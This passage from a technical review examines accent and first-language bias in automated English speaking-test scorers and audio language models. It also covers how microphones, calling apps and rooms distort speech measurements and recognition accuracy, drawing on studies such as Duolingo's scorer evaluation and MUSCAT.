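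*Read to Hear*, by Chen, Ma and Hirschberg (2025), shows how the two standards can conflict over a single word. A learner read "maybe we should get some cake", and the phoneme recogniser detected an extra "m" and a different vowel in "maybe", which human annotators had scored 10 out of 10. Chen and colleagues listened again, thought the word unclear and added a sound-matching step to catch such cases. This makes the scorer better if the aim is accurate articulation, but if the aim is to be understood, the annotators may have been right to give the word full marks.

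A test's documentation can use the word "intelligibility" without making clear which standard the software applies. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated scoring of an English exam widely accepted by universities, and it lists correct pronunciation and natural rhythm and stress under "intelligibility". These can help a listener, but software has to measure "correct" and "natural" against some reference speakers, and a learner can sound different from them and still be easy to understand.

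Intelligibility is also a difficult standard to apply because it depends on who is listening. A Korean learner's English may be clear to a colleague in Seoul but hard to follow for someone in Glasgow who has never met a Korean speaker. Human examiners differ in the same way, and Cai and colleagues cite several studies in which familiarity with an accent affected the marks. Test makers who adopt this standard therefore have to decide which listeners should be able to understand the learner.

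Whether a score difference counts as bias depends on the standard used to judge pronunciation. Suppose that speakers of languages A and B are equally easy to understand, so both groups would average 4 out of 6 for intelligibility, but for closeness to a native accent A would average 4 and B would average 3. A scorer that gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 3 is accurate by the native standard. By the intelligibility standard, it scores speakers of B a point too low on average because of their accent. If the company changes the scorer so that both groups average 4, the scores fit the intelligibility standard but are a point too high for B by the native standard. A statistical test can't settle which standard to use, because the test needs a measure of true ability, and people who favor different standards would choose different measures.

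### The Duolingo study

Cai and colleagues, who work for Duolingo, chose to score intelligibility and then checked their scorer for differences between first languages. They used 2,624 speech samples from 1,312 people who took the Duolingo English Test between February 2022 and March 2023. In each sample, which lasted about 30 seconds, the speaker described a picture, told a story or argued a point. The team sorted the 29 most common first languages other than English into 13 groups by language family and region, most with 78 to 115 people, and added native English speakers for comparison.

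Expert raters gave each sample one mark from 1 to 6, corresponding to the levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which run from A1 for beginners to C2. The mark covered articulation, stress and intonation, and overall control of the sounds. Two raters did most of the marking, and about a fifth of the main set was marked by both. Their marks for these shared samples never differed by more than two points, and differed by two only five times.

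These answers had no script, so the team took the expected words from Whisper's transcript. If Whisper mistranscribes a word because of the speaker's accent, the scorer checks for the wrong sounds.

The researchers trained the scorer on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. They compared several scorers' marks with the human marks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of marks put everyone in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

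| Scorer | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Second human rater | .86 |
| Duolingo's new scorer | .82 |
| Microsoft, prosody score | .77 |
| Microsoft, pronunciation score | .75 |
| Whisper's confidence | .72 |
| Duolingo's network, trained on speechocean762 | .71 |
| GOP | .66 |

The new scorer agreed with human raters almost as closely as two people agreed with each other, and its lead over every other system was statistically significant. Most of that lead came from Duolingo's data, because the scorer had been trained on these raters' marks on this test and Microsoft's had not. When the same network was instead trained on speechocean762, a public collection of marked recordings, it did worse than Microsoft's scorer and about as well as Whisper's plain confidence score.

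A high correlation is poor evidence of equal treatment. Speakers of Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, supplied 7% of the samples. If software lowered each of their scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the overall correlation would fall only from .82 to about .818, so detecting such a penalty requires a separate test.

### Comparing people with the same human mark

The test that Cai and colleagues used is differential feature functioning. It checks whether members of a group get higher or lower scores than other people of the same ability. For each group, they fitted the regression

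$$F_i = b_0 + b_1 G_i + b_2 \theta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $F_i$ is the automated score of sample $i$, $G_i$ is 1 if the speaker belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_i$ is the human mark. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is whatever the others leave unexplained. The coefficient $b_1$ is the difference in automated score between group members and everyone else with the same human mark. Scores and marks are in standard deviations, so a $b_1$ of −0.2 would mean that the software places the group a fifth of a standard deviation below people whom the raters judged equal.

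The team ran this analysis for gender, for Windows against Mac computers, and for 14 language groups, with German and English speakers separated. The new scorer had minimal gender bias but was biased against two of the 14 language groups. The article's discussion singles out the Indo-Aryan group, whose languages also include Urdu, Punjabi, Gujarati and Nepali. Every scorer in the comparison gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same human mark, and the gap was largest for Duolingo's scorer.

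The article plots the regression coefficients in a chart but does not print their values. The figures in its text are average marks from human raters. Windows users averaged −0.14 and Mac users 0.34, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. Indo-Aryan speakers averaged −0.127 and everyone else 0.009. These differences help to explain the bias but do not measure it, because the regression is meant to remove them.

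Cai and colleagues suggest that the scorer learned to associate lower audio quality with lower marks, since their data had about 2.5 times as many samples from Windows users as from Mac users, and the Windows users' marks were lower. When the sounds leave a scorer uncertain, it makes the smallest error on average by moving its estimate towards the usual mark for recordings of that kind. If the recording revealed the group perfectly, the resulting bias would be roughly

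$$b_1 \approx \frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\rho$ is the scorer's correlation with the human marks, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average marks of the group and of everyone else. For $\rho = 0.82$ the fraction is 0.4, which gives a bias of about −0.19 for Windows users. The real effect of this mechanism is probably smaller, because the recordings overlap a great deal. Their average signal-to-noise ratio was 29 decibels on Windows and 31 on Macs, with a spread of 7 on each.

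GOP, Whisper and Microsoft's scorer were not trained on these marks, yet they also gave Windows users lower scores. The recordings themselves may therefore affect scores, since microphones and their software can alter speech sounds. The gap was wider for Duolingo's scorer, which fits the idea that training on the marks added to it.

The same formula gives only about −0.05 for Indo-Aryan speakers. With at most 186 samples in the group, a coefficient must reach about −0.08 to be statistically significant, so the difference in average marks probably doesn't explain the whole result. Cai and colleagues mention weaker recognition of these speakers' sounds as another possible cause.

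The differences between language groups could also be due to chance. The researchers counted any result with a p-value below .05 as significant. Even if a scorer treated everyone alike, 14 independent tests would produce two or more such results about 15% of the time. The regression also treats the two samples from each person as coming from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study therefore provides fairly weak evidence that this scorer disadvantages particular language groups. Its evidence on Windows is stronger because all the scorers erred in the same direction and the samples were much larger.

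Part of the Windows gap may come from the method. Human marks contain some random error, and most samples had only one rater. Because Windows users receive lower marks on average, a Windows user's 4 is slightly more likely to be too high than a Mac user's 4. Even a fair scorer would therefore give Windows users slightly lower scores, on average, than Mac users with the same human mark. With rater reliability of about .85, this would produce an apparent bias of about −0.07 for Windows users and −0.02 for Indo-Aryan speakers.

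Other features of the study could hide bias. The team left out recordings that raters marked as too poor to judge. The article's counts suggest that about a tenth of all samples were dropped before the evaluation, so the comparison may not include the worst microphones at all. The language groups are also broad, and the Slavic group includes Uzbek, a Turkic language, with Russian and Ukrainian. If the scorer favoured one language in a group and penalised another, the two effects would partly cancel.

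The most serious limitation is that the method treats the human mark as correct. If the raters mark down an accent they rarely hear and the scorer reproduces their marks, $b_1$ is zero and the analysis shows no bias. Good agreement between the raters doesn't rule this out, because people with the same training can share a bias.

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used a much larger panel of about 80 trained raters, who marked each of 130 learners' conversations for how well the speaker would communicate with other non-native speakers. Pairs of raters agreed only loosely on fluency (average correlation .39), but the average over the whole panel was very stable. A panel this large makes the result depend less on a few people's judgments. But the data cover ten Asian backgrounds, with only 18 to 20 speakers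 in each of the six larger groups and four in each of the others, too few to show whether a scorer is fair to them.

Cai and colleagues wrote that they would have to address the scorer's limitations before using it in the live test. Duolingo has since begun using an updated version, with changes meant to reduce both gaps.

### Earlier tests and the shortage of data

Concern that first language affects scores in automated speaking tests predates these neural scorers. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), researchers at the company that makes the TOEFL, used simulated and real data to show how a test taker's native language can affect automated scores. They concluded that total fairness may be unattainable because different definitions of fairness can require different solutions.

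The Duolingo figures show how two reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. One requires that people of equal ability get equal scores on average, whatever their group. The other requires that people with equal scores be equally able on average, whatever their group. An imperfect scorer can't generally satisfy both when the groups differ in average ability. Moving uncertain estimates towards a group's average helps with the second but violates the first.

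Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, found no significant differences between children from seven home-language groups. They studied 9,505 answers to one question from an English test for American pupils in the second and third grades. Google's recogniser transcribed the answers, and a language model marked the text from 0 to 2, mainly on whether the child had answered the question. Pronunciation could affect the mark only by causing transcription errors.

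That result gives only limited reassurance. The difference closest to significance was in how hard the question was for Vietnamese-speaking and Spanish-speaking children of the same overall proficiency, with a p-value of .0025 against a threshold of .0018. Unlike Cai and colleagues, Kwako and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but they set the false discovery rate at 2.5%. At the more usual 5%, the threshold would have been .0036 and the difference would have been significant. They also removed 642 answers, some silent and others whispered, for which Google's recogniser returned no text. If the recogniser failed more often for one language group, removing those answers would hide part of the problem. The researchers declined to generalise from one short question and expected more bias in longer answers and among older pupils.

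Few studies compare first languages, in large part because of the public data available. The standard collection for training and testing pronunciation scorers, speechocean762, has 5,000 short English recordings with human marks for sounds, words and sentences. All 250 speakers, children and adults, have Mandarin as their first language. *MuFFIN* was developed and tested on it, and Chen and colleagues used it as one of their two test sets. A high score on speechocean762 shows that a system agrees with human judges about Mandarin speakers reading aloud, but not whether it would give a Turkish or Arabic speaker of equal ability the same mark.

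The collection can also shape what a scorer treats as good pronunciation. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) trains its scorer on the speechocean762 sentences that judges marked 9 or 10 out of 10, and tests it on the others. Its examples of good English therefore come from successful learners instead of native speakers, which suits the intelligibility standard. But these learners all speak Mandarin as their first language, and a Spanish speaker who is just as easy to understand may sound different from them.

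L2-ARCTIC is more varied but has only four speakers per first language, and it has labels for whether individual sounds are right or wrong but no ratings of overall speech quality. Testing companies have much larger collections but often publish only a single figure for all speakers. For the TOEFL speaking section, Manna and colleagues report a correlation of .89 between automated and human scores, compared with .96 between two human raters. In their chapter on scoring, they state that the company tests its models for fairness to subgroups, but they give no results by first language.

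## Do audio language models mark down accents that they understand?

An audio language model is a large language model that takes sound as input and can answer questions about it or grade it. In a speaking test, one such model can replace a chain of separate programs. In the chain, a recogniser writes a transcript, a pronunciation scorer marks the sounds, and another program marks the content of the answer from the transcript alone. If $X$ is the recording and $W$ the transcript, the two designs compute the content mark $s$ as

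$$s_{\text{chain}} = f(W), \qquad s_{\text{audio}} = g(X)$$

When a system transcribes speech and then marks the transcript, accent can change the content mark only by changing the transcript. An audio language model receives the words, the voice and the sound of the room as one input. Nothing in its design prevents accent from affecting the content mark, even when the model recognises every word correctly.

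Marking from text isn't automatically neutral either. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a language model to mark 12,100 TOEFL essays by people with 11 first languages. Within each of three proficiency bands, speakers of European languages got consistently higher scores than speakers of East Asian languages. The bands are coarse, so the European group may have included more of the stronger writers in each one. But a first language also affects grammar and word choice, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of the voice have to keep the words the same.

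### Identical words, different marks

For *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a study presented in October 2026, a University of Washington team generated synthetic voices with five accents speaking identical scripts. Four audio language models scored each recording from 1 to 7 for delivery and again for content, and the team used 52 human speakers as a check. Some accents got lower content scores for the same words, and the penalties were linked to an accent's acoustic distance from American speech.

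The content scores are more revealing than the delivery scores, because neither intelligibility nor closeness to native speech is a reason to give an identical script a lower content score. A strong accent could justify a lower delivery score if the standard is closeness to native speech.

One possible cause is that these models, like many recognisers, predict each new piece of text partly from what they have already written. If a model writes a low delivery mark first, that mark becomes part of the input for the content mark. Suppose a test averages the two marks and an accent lowers a candidate's delivery mark by half a point. The overall mark falls by a quarter of a point, or by half a point if the content mark drops by the same amount. Asking for the two marks in separate requests would show whether the delivery mark affects the content mark.

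The models' written explanations called some speakers hard to understand even though their speech had been easy to transcribe. Both can be true, because software can recover words that a human listener would miss. But such explanations are poor evidence of what produced a score. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested voice assistants on scripts that mentioned one country, read in the accent of another. Three of the four systems mostly named the country in the script, and cited acoustic features that were not in the recording to support the answer. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most 1 of 15 runs for any speaker. The best system, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, was right in 13 of 15 runs for the Indian speaker and none for the Mandarin speaker.

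A model that receives the sound also doesn't necessarily use the relevant part of it. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) kept the transcript fixed and varied the emotion or intonation, so that a model had to rely on the voice to judge which reply suited the speaker. Models that did well on a matching test were often less reliable as ordinary judges. Irrelevant features of the sound can also affect the verdict. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that six speech judges consistently rewarded louder audio. An accent test therefore has to equalise loudness, or a group with quieter recordings will seem to be marked down for its accent.

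### Spoken multiple-choice questions

An earlier study, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026), found much less sensitivity to accent. It tested nine models on BiasInEar, a benchmark the team built from 400 exam-style multiple-choice questions. Synthetic voices read each question in English, Chinese and Korean, with two or three accents per language, a male and a female voice for each accent, and the answer options in two orders.

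Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 80.1% for American, 79.5% for Indian and 79.4% for British English, averaged over both voices and both orders of the answer options. With 400 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Reversing the answer options lowered its accuracy in English by 2.3 points on average, a larger effect than that of accent.

A model can be equally accurate in two accents and still answer individual questions differently. If it gets 320 questions right in each accent, 20 of those it got right in the first may be wrong in the second, offset by 20 others it got right only in the second. Wei and colleagues therefore also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when a model always gives the same answer and 0 when its answers agree no more often than chance. Kappa was about 0.4 to 0.8 across accents and genders. This inconsistency is tolerable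 when averaged over many answers, but it would make a test that asks each person ten questions noticeably erratic.

The team also had Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma 3n E4B transcribe the question first and then answer from the text. Their answers became more consistent across accents, which is what one would expect if the voice had been affecting the answers directly. Asking Gemini to reason step by step before answering also raised its agreement across accents, by about a fifth.

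BiasInEar's English accents are American, British and Indian, so it leaves out those that gave recognisers the most trouble in McGuire's tests. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) includes two more accents and newer models, and reports how often the models answered spoken questions correctly:

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
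| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models made almost twice as many errors on Mandarin-accented questions as on American ones. If the comparison had covered only American and Indian accents, the gap would have been 2 to 3 points, and the models would have looked fairly robust. Part of BiasInEar's reassuring result may therefore come from its choice of accents. The figures don't separate words that the model misheard from words that it recognised but handled differently, and neither model was grading speakers.

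### Does the task explain the disagreement?

Accent can more easily affect a grade than an answer to a multiple-choice question, because a grade is a judgment about the speaker, while the right answer to the question is the same whoever asks it. If this explains the disagreement, accent should matter more whenever a model has to evaluate the speaker.

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with human voices. They gave the models five open-ended tasks with recordings of 406 second-language speakers reading the Speech Accent Archive's standard paragraph. They repeated the experiment with 24 speakers from L2-ARCTIC, each reading the same 400 sentences. Another language model then reduced each response to a few attributes, such as the hobby suggested or the salary level recommended.

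For each attribute, the researchers compared the mix of answers that each group received, $P_g$, with the average mix over all $G$ groups, $\bar{P}$:

$$\text{nTVD} = \frac{100}{1-\frac{1}{G}} \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|P_g(v)-\bar{P}(v)\right|$$

The result is 0 if every group gets the same mix of answers and 100 if no two groups have any in common. The table gives the average over the 12 models.

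| Task | Archive paragraph | L2-ARCTIC sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| Profile a luxury shopper | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Write a story | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Cast an actor | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Assess a job candidate | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The accent effect depends on the task, even within one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 22.5 for hobbies on the archive's paragraph, the highest of the 12 models, and 0 for job candidates. Assessing a job candidate is the task most like marking a speaking test, yet it had the smallest accent effect, which is the opposite of what the simple explanation predicts.

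But a low score on this task is weak evidence of fairness. Lin and colleagues point out that most models called nearly everyone moderately competent and recommended average pay, which left little room for differences between accents. The archive's paragraph is about a shopping errand, so it offers almost no basis for a hiring judgment. Seven of the 12 models showed statistically significant accent differences on the task with the more varied L2-ARCTIC sentences, compared with one model with the paragraph.

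A small average can also hide harm to one group. If a model recommends standard pay for everyone in five groups but entry-level pay for 7% of the sixth, the score for that attribute is only 2.3.

VIBE's measure has two further limits as a test for penalties. It measures the size of a difference between groups but not which group is worse off, so suggesting football to one group and chess to another counts as much as offering one group less money. And because all the speakers in the accent tests had learned English as a second language, the score would be zero if a model marked them all down by the same amount relative to Americans. The University of Washington's comparison with American speech could detect such a penalty.

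Comparing VIBE with an older test, *VoiceBBQ* (2025), gives some support to the idea that the task matters. *VoiceBBQ* uses questions designed to bring out stereotypes. Qwen2-Audio showed almost no difference between accents on these questions, which *VoiceBBQ* attributes to the part of the model that processes sound. In VIBE, the same model showed significant differences when it profiled shoppers and wrote stories. If the model's design filtered out accent altogether, these open-ended tasks should have shown no differences between accents either.

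Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, show that the measurement method can matter as much as the task. They cloned one male and one female voice for each of six English accents and had each voice ask three models the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received only the text of each question and answer, rated the 2,880 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Accent had no significant effect on these ratings (p = 0.33).

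When the same judge compared answers two at a time, those given to Eastern European voices lost 192 comparisons and won 142 (p = 0.007). Eighteen human raters, who picked the best and worst of four answers, also ranked these answers last, with answers to Chinese-accented voices just above. Their choices suggest that a rater would prefer an answer given to an American voice over one given to an Eastern European voice about 64% of the time. The 1-to-5 scores had not shown this difference because many answers got a 3.

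Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed the Eastern European voices with a word error rate (WER) of 5.8%, lower than for any other accent, so poor recognition doesn't explain the result. The low-rated answers were mostly generic and about half as long as the high-rated ones, but they weren't rude. A learner who asks a spoken tutor for help might get shorter, more generic advice and have no way of noticing.

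Each accent had only two voices, though, so the result may reflect those two people more than Eastern Europeans in general. Human raters also placed the answers to Indian voices above those to American ones, so answers don't simply get worse as speakers sound less American. Better models may have smaller differences. Average helpfulness varied by 0.59 points between accents for LFM2-Audio, the smallest of the three models, and by 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni, the largest.

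The studies may disagree for several reasons, including differences in the task, the choice of accents and the fineness of the scale. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers could give the same models the same recordings twice, once as questions to answer and once as answers to grade.

### Synthetic voices

Researchers can use synthetic speech to produce identical words in many accents, but the software may not produce every accent equally well. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), a collection of listeners' ratings of accented speech, found signs of this. Most speech generators learn mainly from American recordings, and the paper suggests that their output therefore fits American listeners' expectations better. If a generator's Nigerian voice sounds slightly mechanical and its American voice does not, a grader may mark the Nigerian voice down for sounding mechanical, which would look like a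 penalty for the accent.

The study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues could also underestimate the effect on real speakers, because voice cloning may have weakened the accents. They checked the cloned voices with a small version of Whisper and found nearly the same WER for every accent, between 10.8% and 11.5%, which they took as a sign that the voices were comparable. But Whisper's smaller versions usually make many more errors on real second-language speech than on native speech.

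Human recordings solve this problem but bring back others, since real speakers also differ in pace, confidence and microphone. As a compromise, Wei and colleagues cloned the voices of three real people for their English questions. The uncertainty of most models' answers varied with accent about as much as before, but for Gemma 3n E2B it varied only about a fifth as much. At least one model's apparent sensitivity to accent therefore depended heavily on which synthetic voices the researchers used.

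### Human examiners

Accent also biases human examiners. *To hire or not to hire*, a study of hiring decisions, found that evaluators rated people with standard accents as more competent, and that this influenced whom they chose to hire. Evaluators who were not native speakers did the same. This resembles the lower content scores, because in both cases the accent affects the judgment of something else.

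Instructions can make people mark down accents less. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners rated English with a stronger Japanese accent as less natural. Telling them to judge only whether the voice sounded human, or telling them that the speakers were not native, weakened this effect but did not remove it. Japanese listeners penalised the accent less than native English speakers did, possibly because they knew it better.

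A lower score from a model therefore does not prove that a candidate would have done better with a human examiner. A comparison would require both to mark the same recordings. A test company can reduce human bias by averaging the marks of several examiners who are familiar with different accents, since some of their biases will cancel. Running one model several times averages out its random variation but not a consistent accent penalty.

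## How much do the microphone, the software and the room change the result?

Two learners with the same pronunciation can get different transcripts and marks if one wears a headset in a carpeted bedroom and the other talks to a laptop in a tiled kitchen. The microphone, software and room all change the sound, and some changes degrade speech more than others.

### What each link does to the sound

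No microphone responds equally to all frequencies. A cheap one, or one behind a small hole in a phone case, may boost some frequency bands and weaken others. A recogniser's features measure the energy in each band, so the microphone changes them directly. Within each band, the change is the same number of decibels throughout the recording, so software can remove much of it by subtracting the band's average level. Noise and echo vary from moment to moment, so this correction doesn't remove them.

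Away from walls, moving a microphone from distance $d_1$ to $d_2$ from the speaker's mouth lowers the level of the direct sound by $20\log_{10}(d_2/d_1)$ decibels. The voice is therefore about 9.5 decibels weaker at a laptop 45 centimetres away than at a phone held 15 centimetres away. The noise of a fan across the room barely changes, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) falls by about the same amount.

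Engineers describe echo by the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. It might be 0.3 seconds in a furnished bedroom and 1 second in a bare classroom. A tenth of a second after a vowel stops, its echo has faded by 20 decibels in the bedroom but only 6 in the classroom. An "f" or "th" can be more than 20 decibels weaker than the vowel before it, so in the classroom the vowel's echo may cover the consonant.

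Wireless headsets can also remove high frequencies. A digital signal can carry frequencies only up to half its number of samples per second. Older Bluetooth headsets send the microphone signal at 8,000 samples per second, like a traditional telephone line, so nothing above 4,000 hertz gets through. Newer ones usually send 16,000 or more. Many headsets switch to this narrower link when an app opens the microphone, even if music sounded fine just before.

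Calling and messaging apps then compress the signal and often permanently discard detail. Sanker, Babinski and colleagues explain in *(Don't) try this at home!* that the software may store a repeating wave, such as a vowel, in shortened form and rebuild it later, which can shift its frequencies. Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down. This helps a distant speaker, but it raises the room noise during pauses and can reduce the differences in loudness that mark stress.

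Noise suppression estimates which parts of the sound are noise and reduces them. It can also weaken the consonants "s", "f" and "th", which are themselves a kind of noise because speakers produce them by forcing air through a narrow gap. Sanker and colleagues report a reviewer's concern that developers train these filters overwhelmingly on English, which could make the filters more likely to damage the sounds of other languages.

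Losing bandwidth can obscure the same consonants. Much of the energy of "s" is above 4,000 hertz, and some is above 8,000. A connection that cuts off these frequencies leaves only a faint hiss that resembles "f", which is why people spelling a name over the telephone say "S for sugar". "F" and "th" are weak at all frequencies and sound similar even in a good recording, so a little noise makes them hard to tell apart.

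Suppose a learner reads "sink" correctly. With a good microphone, a pronunciation scorer gives "s" a probability of 0.9 in every slice, for a goodness of pronunciation (GOP) of −0.11. Over an old Bluetooth headset, it might give "s" 0.45, "f" 0.3 and "th" 0.2. The GOP falls to −0.80, so an app with a cut-off of −0.7 reports an error. If speakers of the learner's first language often confuse "s" and "th", a teacher would have little reason to doubt the report. Training the scorer on narrowband recordings would help it recognise the weakened "s", but couldn't restore frequencies that the headset never sent.

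### The same speech on several devices

Nobody says a sentence the same way twice, so phoneticians compare devices by recording one performance on several at once. They usually measure pitch, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and formants, the resonant frequencies of the throat and mouth. The first formant rises as the mouth opens, the second rises as the tongue moves forward, and together they largely identify a vowel.

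Zhang, Jepson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing acoustic analyses of speech data collected remotely*, asked seven people to hold eight vowels for a few seconds each. A professional recorder, a phone and a laptop running Zoom recorded the vowels at the same time. The phone app saved the sound in a lossless format, which keeps every detail the microphone captured, while Zoom used lossy compression. The table gives the average difference from the professional recorder in hertz, measured with Praat, a standard speech analysis program.

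| | Phone, lossless | Laptop, Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| First formant | −3 | −31 |
| Second formant | +13 | −196 |
| Third formant | +46 | −363 |

Pitch was reliable on both the phone and Zoom. None of the phone's differences was statistically significant, but all three of Zoom's formant shifts were, and the second formant shifted by about 13% of its average value. Some of these differences come from the analysis software rather than the sound. With another program, VoiceSauce, the second formant was 90 hertz too low on both the phone and Zoom.

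Participants also held the phone closer, 10 to 20 centimetres from the mouth, while the laptop stood 40 to 50 centimetres away and had a different microphone. The phone's better result is therefore good evidence for recording locally on a nearby device, but it doesn't show how much of Zoom's error came from compression rather than from distance or the microphone.

Freeman and De Decker (2021), in *Remote sociophonetic data collection*, kept distance and hardware constant by placing identical iPads 30 to 40 centimetres from each speaker, one recording offline and the others running Zoom, Skype and Microsoft Teams. All three apps preserved the vowels' positions relative to each other but shifted their absolute frequencies, especially between about 750 and 1,500 hertz. Teams was the most accurate app for the woman they recorded and the least accurate for the man, while Skype was the reverse.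 With only two speakers, we can't attribute this difference to gender, but it does mean no single correction for an app would suit every voice. A weak Wi-Fi signal made almost no further difference to the vowels.

Results for whole sentences were similar to those for single vowels. *Investigating differences in lab-quality and remote recording methods with dynamic acoustic measures* (Zhang, Jepson and Chuang, 2024), a study of eight speakers, again found pitch reliable on every device. The first formant was 11 hertz too low with the phone app, 17 with Zoom's default settings and 43 with the Zoom setting that turns off its sound processing. The two Zoom settings ran on different laptops, so either the microphones or the sound processing could explain the difference between them. The first formants of the American vowels in "bit" and "bet" differ by well over 100 hertz, so a shift of 43 moves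 a vowel part of the way towards its neighbour.

Sanker and colleagues also measured consonants. Three women read 94 words in front of six devices, although a recording error removed one of them from the device statistics. The team then replayed the recordings through several apps. They described "s" and similar sounds by their centre of gravity, the average frequency of a sound weighted by its energy. It was about 1,170 hertz higher on a laptop's built-in microphone than on the reference recorder, and about 900 hertz lower through Facebook Messenger. Part of the laptop difference may have arisen because the reference recorder picked up air conditioning and street noise, and low-pitched noise lowers the average.

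Most of the devices and apps preserved the contrasts between sounds, even where the measurements changed. In Messenger recordings, however, "s" and "sh" no longer differed in their centre of gravity, so a scorer that relied on this measure could not distinguish "sip" from "ship".

The apps also changed where the alignment software put the boundaries between sounds. Through Messenger, Skype and Zoom, vowels measured 18 to 32 milliseconds longer than on the reference, and consonants 9 to 12 milliseconds shorter. GOP averages over the slices assigned to a sound, so moving a boundary can leave part of a consonant out of its score or include part of the neighbouring vowel.

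Zoom had by far the highest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), about 42 decibels higher than that of the recording it was replaying. Zoom can't have added information about the voice. Sanker and colleagues attribute the increase to noise suppression, which makes the gaps between words quieter. An app that checks the SNR before accepting a recording could therefore approve audio that the software has distorted.

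### Error rates by device

Shifts that matter to a phonetician may not affect a recogniser, which has learned from many microphones and can use context. In an early test, *Libri-Adapt* (2020), Mathur and colleagues recorded audiobook speech with six microphones of the kind found in phones and small devices. They combined these with three accents and four noise conditions to make 72 versions of the test, then measured how well DeepSpeech2, a recogniser of the time, performed when the conditions differed from those in training. Newer recognisers have been trained on much more varied data.

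*MUSCAT* (Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison, based on six conversations about scientific papers in which one person spoke English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. Three devices recorded simultaneously: Meta's Aria smart glasses, worn by one speaker, a conference camera, and a small microphone array attached to a Raspberry Pi computer. The table gives Whisper's word error rate (WER) on manually segmented recordings.

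| Speech | Glasses | Conference camera | Microphone array |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 12.1% | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| English, not wearing the glasses | 9.7% | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| English, wearing them | 15.1% | 21.2% | 39.1% |
| German, wearing them | 8.7% | 12.2% | 15.0% |
| Turkish, not wearing them | 16.6% | 16.0% | 23.5% |
| Chinese, wearing them | 9.3% | 15.0% | 18.7% |
| Vietnamese, wearing them | 26.3% | 24.2% | 23.0% |

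The devices recorded the same words at the same moment, so these differences come from the recording channel. The camera and the microphone array stood in about the same place, yet their overall error rates differed by nearly 6 percentage points. For the one English speaker who wore the glasses, the WER was 2.6 times as high on the array as on the glasses. Wearing the microphone usually lowered the WER, but the Vietnamese speaker's WER was lowest on the array.

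The device mattered much less when software had to divide the conversation into segments. With the better of two automatic methods, the WER was 23.2% for the glasses, 22.8% for the camera and 21.9% for the array. Errors in separating the speakers and languages outweighed the differences between microphones. Live captions depend on automatic segmentation, so a better microphone may help them less than the first table suggests. However, these conversations were unusually hard to segment because the language changed with the speaker. The collection is also small, with about 65 minutes of speech from 11 speakers.

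Changes in sound quality don't always change test scores. *Do Face Masks Introduce Bias in Speech Technologies?* (Loukina, Evanini and colleagues, 2020) compared candidates who had to wear masks for an English speaking test during the pandemic with a matched group who took it before masks were required. The two groups' recordings differed on a range of acoustic measures, and their speech patterns differed slightly, but neither the human nor the automated scores differed. This suggests that scoring can tolerate mild, steady muffling. It is weaker evidence about echo, dropouts or heavy compression. In Duolingo's study, by contrast, every scorer gave lower scores to Windows users.

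### Does poor audio hurt all groups equally?

In MUSCAT, switching from the conference camera to the microphone array raised the Turkish speaker's word error rate by 7.5 points and slightly lowered the Vietnamese speaker's. One person per language is too few to say whether poor audio hurts some groups more than others. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala and colleagues tested this by artificially degrading about 43,000 recordings and running them through nine recognisers.

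The recordings came from two collections. Fair-Speech has Americans from seven ethnic groups reading prompts for a voice assistant, and Common Voice has volunteers reading sentences in various accents, six of which had enough recordings to compare. For each kind of damage, the researchers divided the max/min ratio between groups by its value on the undamaged recordings:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{max/min ratio, damaged}}{\text{max/min ratio, clean}}$$

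They call this the gap amplification ratio. A ratio above 1 means the damage has widened the relative gap between the worst-served and best-served groups, and a ratio below 1 means it has narrowed it.

| Damage | Levels | Effect on the relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | SNR of 20, 10 and 0 decibels | Ethnic groups: narrower for most models at 0 decibels (0.59–0.97). Accents: wider for some models, up to 1.63 |
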